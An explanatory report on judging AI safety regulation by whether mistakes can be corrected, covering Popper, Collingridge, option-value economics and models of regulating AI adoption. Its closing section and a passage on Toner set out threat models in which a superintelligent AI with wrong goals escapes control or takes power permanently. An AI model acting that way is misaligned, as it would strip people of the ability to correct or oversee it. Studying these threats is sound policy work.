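# Judging AI Safety Proposals by Whether Society Can Still Correct Its Mistakes

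## What does it mean to judge a safety rule by whether its mistakes can be corrected?

Error correction, in politics and in the governance of technology, means noticing that a decision was mistaken, finding out why, and changing it before the damage becomes too great. It matters for AI because legislators are writing safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, while experts still disagree about how dangerous those models are and which precautions work. A rule that is too lax allows harm that a stricter one would have prevented, while a rule that is too strict keeps useful products from appearing and leads small developers to give up. Legislators cannot know in advance which mistake they are making, and they may well be making both in different clauses of the same law.

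Judging a safety rule by whether its mistakes can be corrected means assuming that any rule may turn out wrong, then asking how soon anyone would notice and how hard the mistake would be to fix. Another approach is to forecast the consequences of each proposal and pick the best.

Five mechanisms are common in AI laws and bills. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. Disclosure is a duty to publish safety information, including incident reports, or report it to an authority. An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's safety claims and practices. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Licensing requires a company to get an authority's approval before it develops or releases a model. Unlike the other four, a compute threshold only determines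 which developers a rule covers, so legislators must also specify what those developers have to do.

### Reform by small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper gave error correction its best-known political form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Political thinkers since Plato had asked who should rule. Popper wanted to ask instead how to constitute a state "so that bad rulers can be got rid of without bloodshed, without violence", as he restated the question in *From the archives* (1988), an article for The Economist. He expected voters to make mistakes, sometimes on the most important matters, and defended dismissal by majority vote only as the best procedure yet invented for limiting the harm. Applied to a safety rule, his test is whether somebody can remove or amend the rule by an ordinary procedure once it has failed, however wise the people who wrote it were.

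Voting out a government works only if voters can tell whose mistake it was. For that reason Popper preferred two-party systems to proportional representation, under which coalition partners can blame one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that the United States, one of Popper's two models, usually has divided government, which blurs responsibility in much the same way. The case for two parties therefore looks weak, but it is still true that noticing that something has gone wrong is of limited use until someone can trace it to a particular decision. This matters for any law that several bodies administer together.

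Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering" for policy in general. The reformer changes one institution at a time to address a concrete ill such as unemployment or violence, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*), and adjusts. Popper objected to redesigning a whole society at once partly because, when many institutions change together, nobody can work out which change had which effect. Such plans also concentrate power, which tends to silence critics, so the planners lose the reports they need to see that the plan is failing.

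The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view by studying how officials make decisions. In his article on "muddling through" (1959), he argued that complex new decisions are too difficult for anyone to think through fully, so policymakers do better to compare a few options close to current policy, try one, and revise it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, stress that the people a policy is likely to affect, Lindblom's "partisans", also keep adjusting to one another, and that this mutual adjustment prevents the worse mistakes of central planning. Popper's engineer runs a trial and reads the result, whereas Lindblom's process relies on people with something at stake to complain, bargain and resist. An agency that reviews its own AI rule every two years would fit Popper's description fairly well but could still fail Lindblom's if developers,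 users and injured people had no way to force a change.

### The dilemma of control

Mistakes with technology are especially hard to correct, because technology does not stay easy to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to alter the technology, but they can seldom do both at once. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent," Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could have changed its design with little trouble, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead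 in gasoline. Today everyone knows the effects, but other technologies have grown up around the car, a process Collingridge called entrenchment, so changing the car means changing them too.

Collingridge thought people should keep new technologies easy to change later, rather than rely on better forecasting. People make decisions about a new technology under ignorance, meaning that they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. The remedies overlap, and Collingridge treated several of them as equivalent, but each addresses a different way for things to go wrong.

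A decision is *corrigible* if its mistakes are discovered quickly and easily, do little damage in the meantime, and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling describe a case where this kind of discovery failed. In the 1930s, the findings of a scientist named Kehoe, the dominant authority on environmental lead, determined an official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Because so few experts dominated the field, the error was unlikely to face competent criticism.

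*Controllability* is how promptly and cheaply society can redirect the wider course of a technology. Collingridge called the expense of applying a remedy its "control cost". Nuclear power was a leading example of a technology with a high control cost, because reactors are large, take years to build, tie up a great deal of capital and need specialised infrastructure. Those features can save money if the decision to build was right, but they multiply the loss if it was wrong.

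*Flexibility* means keeping several options open. An electricity system made of many small units gives its operators more ways to change course than one that depends on a few large plants, though it loses some economies of scale.

*Low sensitivity to error* means choosing a course on which being wrong makes little difference to the outcome. Energy planners did the reverse, in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. They assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and built large central power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecast appeared to have been right. The planners counted only a power shortage as an error, so overbuilding looked safe and energy efficiency looked like a gamble. Similarly, if an AI regulator counted only accidents, excessive strictness would seem to do no harm, because keeping a useful product off the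 market would not count as an error.

Collingridge admitted that staying correctable is expensive. Croy objects that nobody can work out how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Future mistakes might also be rare or trivial, in which case the money would be wasted. And when a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be reasonable. Croy would therefore ask only that some of the alternatives under development be correctable, and would accept a weaker case for variety as predictions improve.

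This is a good objection, but it seems to apply more strongly to machines than to laws. Anyone can check, without forecasting anything about AI, whether a statute has a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it, or whether an agency may change a threshold without a new vote. The objection does show that the *value* of such provisions depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, and judging that requires some prediction. Genus and Stirling raise a related worry about climate change, where the need for urgent, large-scale change is hard to reconcile with a preference for small steps. They think small steps can sometimes add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

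### Conditions that soften the dilemma

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the industrial democracies often did bring risks under control. Collingridge's dilemma, in its strongest form, would make this impossible. The dilemma conflates knowledge of a risk with the capacity to act on it, and in the successes Parson describes, at least one of the two was greater than Collingridge had supposed.

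In one group, the technology was new but did harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators usually lost the early political fights over such risks but won later ones, as the problem grew and cleaner methods became available. Parson counts this late catching up as success only if the environment can recover and nothing collapses in the meantime.

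Civil aviation and nuclear power make up another group. Engineers could not fully analyse the rare disasters in advance, so they built precaution into the equipment, training and routines. This was easier because the risks were concentrated in relatively few facilities or standard designs, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Parson reports zero projected radiation deaths among the public from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl, he reports roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Nuclear power was Collingridge's prime example of an uncontrollable technology, but he was assessing how hard it would be for a country to change its mind about reactors, whereas Parson counts deaths. Their conclusions are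 compatible because a technology that is safe to run can still be very hard to abandon.

The remaining group is extreme risks from scientific research itself, such as the first experiments with recombinant DNA in the early 1970s. Knowledge was very poor, but control was strong, because governments fund much of the research, scientists in a field know one another, and a moratorium is feasible. Researchers paused, assessed the danger, tightened their laboratory procedures and resumed their work. Parson acknowledges that this may have been good management or luck.

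Three kinds of risk have proved much harder. The first is a newly discovered way of doing harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry was already using on a large scale. The second is risk that depends mostly on how people respond to an invention, as when drivers use smartphones. The third comes from "weakly defined" technologies, which are loose groups of methods that public debate treats as one thing because they share a name. Parson lists artificial intelligence as an example. Rules that target such a technology by name tend to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and small technical advances can fall outside a fixed definition.

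Parson argues that if knowledge will come too late, governments may have to act early rather than wait, and accept some excess control, provided they can later tighten, loosen or change the scope of the controls. Parson would give technically competent bodies more authority to make those changes, and accepts that this moves power away from elected bodies. Popper and Lindblom would both have had questions about that. Experts may repair a rule faster than a parliament can, but voters cannot easily dismiss them, and Kehoe's lead limit shows how experts can go wrong when few outsiders can check their work.

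### How the idea reached AI policy

A version of this argument entered AI policy through Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel divided political views into "dynamism", which favours constant creation, discovery and competition, and "stasis", which favours stability and control. Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, applied this distinction to AI in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. Toner thought critics of the AI safety community were wrong to call it hostile to technology or afraid of all risk, and suggested they were actually reacting to a leaning towards stasis in some of its proposals.

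One example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers worldwide real-time surveillance as a defence against inventions that could destroy civilisation. Many people in AI safety long assumed that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Some want to prevent misuse by restricting dangerous capabilities to a few actors. In 2023, some people briefly pushed for licensing the training of frontier models. Toner co-organised two workshops that August on how licensing might work, and the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least at that time. Toner also objects to the habit of asking for a "theory of victory", because it focuses attention on one end state chosen in advance.

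Against these Toner sets Postrel's five "dynamist rules". Rules of this kind:

1. let individuals and groups act on what they themselves know;
2. apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways;
3. permit commitments that are credible, understandable, enduring and enforceable;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
5. set a framework inside which people can build competing sets of more specific rules.

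Toner finds that transparency serves the first, third and fourth of these, and that outside audits serve the third and fifth. Openly released models also do well, although Toner would want some precautionary friction before a frontier model is released. Of the five mechanisms, disclosure and audits therefore fall on the dynamist side and licensing on the other. The essay does not classify compute thresholds or liability.

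Nor does it treat dynamism as a reason to leave AI alone. Toner concedes that advanced AI is itself a threat to a dynamic future. People could use it to seize power and keep it, AI systems could take over, or humans could gradually hand over the ability to steer their own affairs. A busy economy of machines with humans dead or powerless would not count as dynamism, on Toner's reading, since human agency is part of what the word means. Yet preventing these outcomes by a massive concentration of power would also be a failure. Toner says outright that the essay has no real solution to offer. (Whether trial and error makes sense at all when the first serious error might be unrecoverable is a separate problem, and a severe one.)

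The two labels are a rather blunt way to sort proposals. A licence that lapses after two years, from any of several competing authorities, might be easier to correct than a national disclosure law that requires everyone to use the same fixed form. Postrel's list also contains a tension, because one of its five items is enduring commitments, and a rule that is easy to change is hard to rely on.

### Three criteria and their test questions

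Three properties recur in this literature under various names. Reversibility is how easily and completely people can undo a decision or its effects. Decentralized experimentation means that several authorities or firms try different approaches at once, so that observers can compare the results. Feedback speed is how quickly people correct a mistake after making it. Each property can be assessed for both the technology and the safety rule.

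| Criterion | Question about the technology | Question about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can anyone withdraw the model and undo its effects, and at what cost? | Can anyone repeal or adjust the rule by an ordinary procedure, and what would remain afterwards? |
| Decentralized experimentation | Do developers try safety methods that really differ? | Do several authorities run different rules, and can outsiders compare the results? |
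| Feedback speed | How long does it take to get from a model's failure to a fix? | How long does it take to get from the rule's failure to an amendment? |

A safety rule can be easier or harder to reverse than the AI deployment it governs. A legislature may repeal a permissive law quickly, but if a developer has already released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the repeal won't bring back the copies. A company could switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, while the licensing office that approved it, with its staff, its procedures and the firms that have already paid to comply, could last for decades. Any claim that a choice is reversible therefore needs to specify what can be reversed. When a choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, delay has an extra value that economists call quasi-option value.

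Decentralized experimentation requires varied approaches and common measurements, not just many participants. Collingridge noticed that competition can reduce variety when every firm or country races to perfect the same design. Ten developers with near-identical safety practices amount to roughly one experiment, and so do ten states that copy one bill. Varied approaches are not much better without common measurements, since no one can tell which did well.

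Feedback speed is easiest to judge in four parts: detection, diagnosis, decision and change. In Parson's environmental cases, the delay comes at different stages. With CFCs, it came at detection. The chemicals were already in wide use when Molina and Rowland identified the danger to the ozone layer in the 1970s, and the issue then reached politicians quickly. With Los Angeles smog, it came at diagnosis. Anyone could see the smog, but it still had to be traced to car exhaust, which Haagen-Smit did in the 1950s. With climate change, it came at decision. Scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century, and had confirmed that it was large enough to matter two or three decades before the issue reached the policy agenda. With cars, it comes at change, because a new emissions standard leaves millions of dirty vehicles on the road. The four delays add up, so a reporting law that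 shortens detection by a year achieves little if the legislature then needs ten years to act.

This report scores compute thresholds, disclosure, audits, liability and licensing on these three criteria, which together are not an established test. It combines ideas from Popper, Lindblom, Collingridge, Parson and Toner, none of whom combined them in this way. The scores are matters of judgment, and there is no agreed way to weigh a gain on one criterion against a loss on another. Such trade-offs will be common. In his later work, for instance, Collingridge describes learning by trial and error as a process in which rival groups share power and each holds a veto. Every added veto makes a large mistake less likely but slower to repair.

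## When is it worth waiting to keep a choice open?

Putting off a decision means losing the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. In the 1970s economists worked out when waiting is worth that loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, studied development that does lasting damage to the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that could still be built the following year if planners waited, but would permanently destroy public forests once built. Analysts commonly replaced uncertain future benefits with their average and picked the option with the larger total. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a planner who does not mind risk.

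The method goes wrong because it ignores what the planner may learn later. Arrow and Fisher called the missing item, the extra value of delay, quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two estimates of what holding back is worth:

quasi-option value = E[max(B₁, B₀)] − max(E[B₁], E[B₀])

B₁ is the later benefit of developing the land, B₀ is the later benefit of preserving it, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is the average benefit if the planner learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the average benefit if the planner has to choose without learning it. The first term is never smaller than the second, because the planner can always ignore information that doesn't help.

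A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. The *net* benefit of waiting can still be negative if the project would earn enough in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) corrects a critic who had confused quasi-option value with this net benefit. If no new information will arrive, the quasi-option value is zero, however uncertain and irreversible the project may be.

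### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is either safe and yields 10 per period, or dangerous and loses 30 per period. There are two periods, and gains in the second count as much as gains in the first. An authority puts the probability that the technology is safe at 0.8, so one period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
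| Irreversible release now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait while the truth emerges by itself | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Full release that the authority can withdraw after one period | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| Wait, when only use teaches | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversible pilot at one-tenth scale, when only use teaches | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8.2 |

The second-period value is 8 whenever the authority knows by then whether the technology is safe and can still act on that knowledge. It allows the technology if it is safe, which earns 10, and otherwise keeps it off the market, which earns nothing. An authority that waits but learns nothing releases the technology anyway, because releasing it earns 2 on average and keeping it off the market earns nothing.

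The quasi-option value in the waiting case is 8 − 2 = 6. This equals the expected loss that the information prevents, 0.2 × 30 = 6.

Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) turns this into a decision rule. The authority adds to the quasi-option value a "simple option value", which is what the chance to release later is worth even without new information. Here that is 2, since never releasing is worth 0. The authority should wait if the sum, 6 + 2 = 8, exceeds the net present value of releasing now, which is 4. Investment theorists often use another measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which is the value of the best plan when postponement is possible minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. Here it is 8 − 4 = 4. Fisher thought the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger shows that they differ, so it is worth checking which one a writer means by the "option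 value" of a delay.

The result depends on the probability of danger, *q*. Immediate, irreversible release is worth 20 − 80*q* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*q*, so immediate release is better whenever *q* is below one in seven. At *q* = 0.1, it is worth 12 and waiting is worth 9. People who disagree about whether to wait may simply disagree about *q*. The theory is more complicated when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised. One exception is when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

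### Does time teach, or only use?

If people can learn only from use, the value of waiting drops from 8 to 2, which is lower than that of even an irrevocable release. Fisher and Hanemann had already distinguished between learning that requires use and learning that doesn't when writing about land. An oil company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the biologists' situation was more common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage. Economists who write about AI now call the two cases learning by doing and learning by waiting, and they disagree about which applies to AI.

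Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. In their model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, at a rate λ that does not depend on how many sectors have switched. A sector that has switched by then is stuck with the new technology with probability η. Schools are their example: once pupils rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Society's belief μ that a disaster is coming falls as quiet time passes:

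dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds μλη times the loss it would suffer from being stuck. The best path therefore starts slowly, in the sectors where harm would be smallest, and typically speeds up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that the faster a technology's capability grows, the more slowly it should spread after an initial period. Harm grows with capability, so being stuck with the technology does more damage. Fast growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This argument holds only if damage rises in proportion to the technology's power and exceeds its benefits once disaster strikes. It would not hold for a harm that better models reduce, such as careless errors in medical advice.

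Private firms in the model adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. A government that cannot tailor its rules can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In this model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the scale of use, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. With the worked example's numbers, a release that the authority can withdraw is worth 2 + 8*x*, so more use is always better, up to a value of 10 at full scale. Even a pessimist who puts the probability of danger at 0.3 might want a full release. A period of use would lose 2 on average, but the information it yields makes the whole plan worth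 5.

If nobody can reverse the release, the total becomes 2 + 8*x* − 6*x*², because the authority must live with whatever harmful use it has already allowed. The best scale is then two-thirds, worth about 4.7. (Two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra, but these figures follow directly from its set-up.) Gans compares how the prospect of learning changes first-period use in each case, taking as optimists those who would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more:

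| | Reversible use | Irreversible use |
|---|---|---|
| Only use teaches | Everyone speeds up | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Time alone teaches | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Gans's assumption also affects the small pilot's value of 8.2, which holds only if a tenth of the users are enough to reveal any danger. If a tenth of full use gives only a one-in-ten chance of discovering a danger, the pilot is worth 2.8.

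Both kinds of learning occur with AI, and the mix depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work best when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory. They are weaker when harm depends on how people respond. Researchers in a laboratory could find that generative AI makes it harder to assess students, but miss new ways of learning that take years to develop. For harms of this kind, regulators might know little more after a long pause than before it. But learning by doing also requires another design to switch to. Gans fears that by the time harm appears, one design will be so far ahead that no practical alternative remains, and wants governments to fund less popular designs in advance.

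### Trials before release

A trial provides some of the information that comes from use, with much less risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how a regulator should use one. In their model, a single developer can first offer an algorithm to a limited number of users, *n*. The probability of learning something is (*n*/κ)^α, which reaches 1 at κ users. The 8.2 pilot corresponds to the case where κ is at most a tenth of the population.

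The developer in this model is more optimistic than society about harm to others. Economists usually address such harm with a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the damage an activity does to third parties. The tax fails here because the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. The prospect of paying for a disaster will hardly deter a developer who considers one very unlikely. A charge based on expected harm, collected in advance, can correct the final decision about release but may lead the developer to experiment too much.

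Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control release directly, in two stages. First, it either approves the algorithm at once or requires a trial and sets the number of users. Based on the result, it then permits full release or orders withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society. Finance has a similar practice in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. But the proposal assumes that the developer can undo the first release. That is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, but an open-weight model cannot go through a limited public trial.

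Whether a trial is worthwhile also depends on how the harm from wrongly blocking a technology compares with the harm from wrongly allowing it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, analyses these errors with signal detection theory, a method for drawing conclusions from noisy evidence. Regulators should block the technology at once if wrongly blocking it would do far less harm than wrongly allowing it, and allow it at once if wrongly blocking it would do far more. Between these extremes, it is best to wait and monitor. Limits on a sandbox's size and duration keep the harms within this middle range. The range disappears when the evidence doesn't distinguish safe technology from dangerous technology. It also disappears, in effect, for people who don't trust the evidence, and Kaivanto expects them to split into camps according to which error they fear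 more.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period *t*, a firm chooses a level of technology ℓₜ, which can never fall. Society's payoff *v*(θ, ℓ) rises with the level if the technology is good (θ = 1) and falls if it is bad (θ = 0). People learn more about whether the technology is good as the level rises and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator.

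The firm's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex. Convexity means the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. In the worked example, if a firm receives the full gain of 10 but bears only a third of the loss of 30, irreversible release is worth 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) = 12 to it, and waiting is worth 8. The firm releases immediately, although society would do better to wait.

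To set the speed limit, the regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows at each point. That path, ℓ̄, maximises

E[ Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ *v*(θ, ℓₜ) ], subject to ℓₜ ≥ ℓₜ₋₁

where β is the weight on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. The regulator then lets the firm choose any level up to that path and forbids anything above it. Written as a charge φₜ on the firm:

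φₜ = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ ℓ̄ₜ, and φₜ = +∞ if ℓₜ > ℓ̄ₜ

The limit ℓ̄ₜ adapts to the evidence. In the example where time reveals whether the technology is safe, the limit is zero in the first period. In the second, it rises to full scale if the technology has proved safe and otherwise stays at zero.

**Theorem 1** states that this speed limit gives society the best possible guarantee against the worst case. Let F be what the firm knows and U its preferences, and let ℓ* be the path it chooses under a rule φ. The speed limit solves

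max over φ of { min over F and U of E[ Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ *v*(θ, ℓₜ*) ] }

No rule can guarantee a better outcome than direct control by the regulator, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit always does at least as well as direct control. If the firm stays below the limit, it does so because of what it knows or expects to learn. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society, its choice to stay below the limit is good for society too.

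Theorem 2 shows that, if the technology has finitely many possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that is both robust in this sense and time-consistent. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well for every possible firm and better for some. Other robust rules have the same cap but reward the firm for scaling up beneath it, and a regulator would later want to drop the reward. Legislatures can rarely bind their successors, so it helps that later regulators would still have reason to keep the speed limit.

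The theorems require the regulator to observe the level of technology, which the model treats as a single number. For AI, that number could be training computation, the number of users or the degree of autonomy that companies give their systems, and a cap on one of these may push growth into another. The regulator must also be able to make excessive scaling infinitely costly. In practice, fines are finite, and firms may hide what they are doing or move abroad.

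A more awkward assumption is that the regulator wants what society wants. Officials who count only accidents as errors will set ℓ̄ too low, and the mechanism will not correct them. Officials captured by a firm will set it too high. The guarantee is also one-sided, since a cap can restrain a reckless firm but cannot push one that is more timid than society would like, perhaps because it fears lawsuits or wants to protect an older product.

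The model has only one firm, so it leaves out the problem of dividing a cap among rivals and the risk that a competitor will get ahead during a pause. It also assumes that the level can never go down, which fits downloaded weights or habits that have spread through an economy. For a service that a company can switch off, that assumption leads to too much caution. In the worked example, a reversible full release was worth 10 and waiting was worth only 8.

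Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was probably premature, because people learned a great deal from further scaling. A legislature trying their idea would have to delegate a power to change the cap quickly, comparable to the pacing power in the SAFE AI Act.

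### "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to keep their own options open. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Their case starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that, within ten years, developers will build AI as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
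2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build, so governments cannot wait for the technology to arrive.

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in that it would have governments put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparation. They consider a measure justified even if there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing. The only downside that worries them is harm to innovation.

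Winter and Bullock would first have developers publish non-sensitive safety information and report more sensitive details to a national agency. They estimate that one earlier US proposal would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Audits would follow once the publishing and reporting duties were in place. Employees who disclosed serious dangers to the government would be protected from retaliation even if their company had broken no law. Agencies and allied countries would set up secure channels for sharing what they learn.

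Governments also need expertise. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, a basis in law and more money. Governments would pay technical staff more and could keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies. They would also help companies protect model weights from theft, since a government loses control of a model once a foreign power has a copy.

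Winter and Bullock favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. They also favour definitions that an agency can update, unlike the cost threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047. They oppose broad preemption, in which a national law blocks state laws, until a national approach exists to replace them. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a ban on state rules would probably last without a national approach to replace them.

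Winter and Bullock answer several objections to their proposals. One is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that most of the proposals provide knowledge rather than coercive authority, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They admit that quick rulemaking can reduce public participation, but expect an unprepared government to act even less democratically in a crisis. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of government abuse. They welcome private regulators, but point out that a competent public office would still have to license and supervise them.

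The unlimited budget is harder to defend. A 5% chance of some benefit justifies a given expense only if the benefit is large enough, and engineers who join an agency cannot also work on safety in a laboratory. Information has quasi-option value only for someone who can act on it. If an agency discovers a danger but has no power to respond, and Congress takes years to grant it, the government is in much the same position as the authority that waited and learned nothing.

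In the worked example, waiting means keeping the technology off the market, but under radical optionality governments postpone rules while companies continue to release it. Schools, hospitals and software firms may come to depend on AI in the meantime, as cities came to depend on the car, so postponing a rule can commit society as firmly as passing one. If release is irreversible, postponing the rule is worth 4 in the example, and keeping the technology off the market is worth 8. If the government can withdraw the technology after one period, postponing the rule is worth 10 and is the best policy. But if officials need the whole second period to act, postponing the rule is again worth only 4.

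Winter and Bullock's partial answer is that regulation is also hard to reverse, and that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. The investments they recommend in staff and information should also shorten the delay between discovering a danger and acting on it, and better security helps keep withdrawal possible. But their general advice to hold back on regulation would still let a company publish the weights of a powerful model before anyone understood its dangers. An if-then rule could require a delay for such releases without restricting reversible ones, but legislators would have to pass it before the weights were published.

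## What if the first serious mistake cannot be undone?

All the calculations about waiting depend on someone being around afterwards to use what they have learned. Nobody could learn from a trial that ended civilisation, and survivors who were unable to act could do little with what they learned. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could be a trial of this kind. If they are right, it hardly matters how quickly a legislature can amend its AI law.

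### The argument in steps

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper whose surveillance idea Toner criticised, Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to use one, a few people would, and prosecuting them afterwards would not undo the destruction. The hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless policing and international cooperation become far stronger.

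Societies tend to learn from disasters, writing fire codes after fires. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord explains why this fails for existential catastrophes, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe can happen only once, so precautions have to come before the first example, sometimes while it is still unclear whether the danger is real. Besides extinction, the definition covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

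In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Engineers can experiment safely only on a system too weak to escape their control, but their methods have to work the first time they are used on one strong enough to escape.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

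1. People can correct a mistake only if they survive it and keep the power to act.
2. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could take that power away permanently.
3. Tests on weaker systems do not show reliably how a superintelligent one will behave.
4. The first failure that reveals the problem may therefore be the last.
5. So nobody should build such a system until there is good reason, in advance, to think it safe.

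Nobody in this debate seriously disputes the first step. The second and third are claims about AI that could be false, and the fifth also assumes that a ban can work and that its drawbacks are tolerable.

Very large losses also make the calculation about waiting hard to apply. In the earlier worked example, irreversible release beat waiting if the probability of danger was below one in seven. If the loss is 30,000 rather than 30, the cut-off falls to about one in 6,000, and nobody can tell a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 7,000 for a machine that does not exist yet.

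The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two senses of "irreversible" in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). In the first, a choice gives up flexibility, so waiting has an option value. Sunstein's example is climate change. In the second, the loss is different in kind from anything that could be offered in exchange, as with the extinction of a species. A school system built around one AI product is irreversible in the first sense, though a large enough budget would eventually undo it. Human extinction is irreversible in both. Sunstein has also pointed out that precautions can cause irreversible losses, which matters for any proposal to halt AI.

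### A proposal to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have worked out what a halt would involve. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. People could keep using existing models.

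Since better algorithms can make up for less computation, the coalition would also prohibit some research. It would track AI chips from the factory onwards and require any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) to be kept in a monitored facility. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

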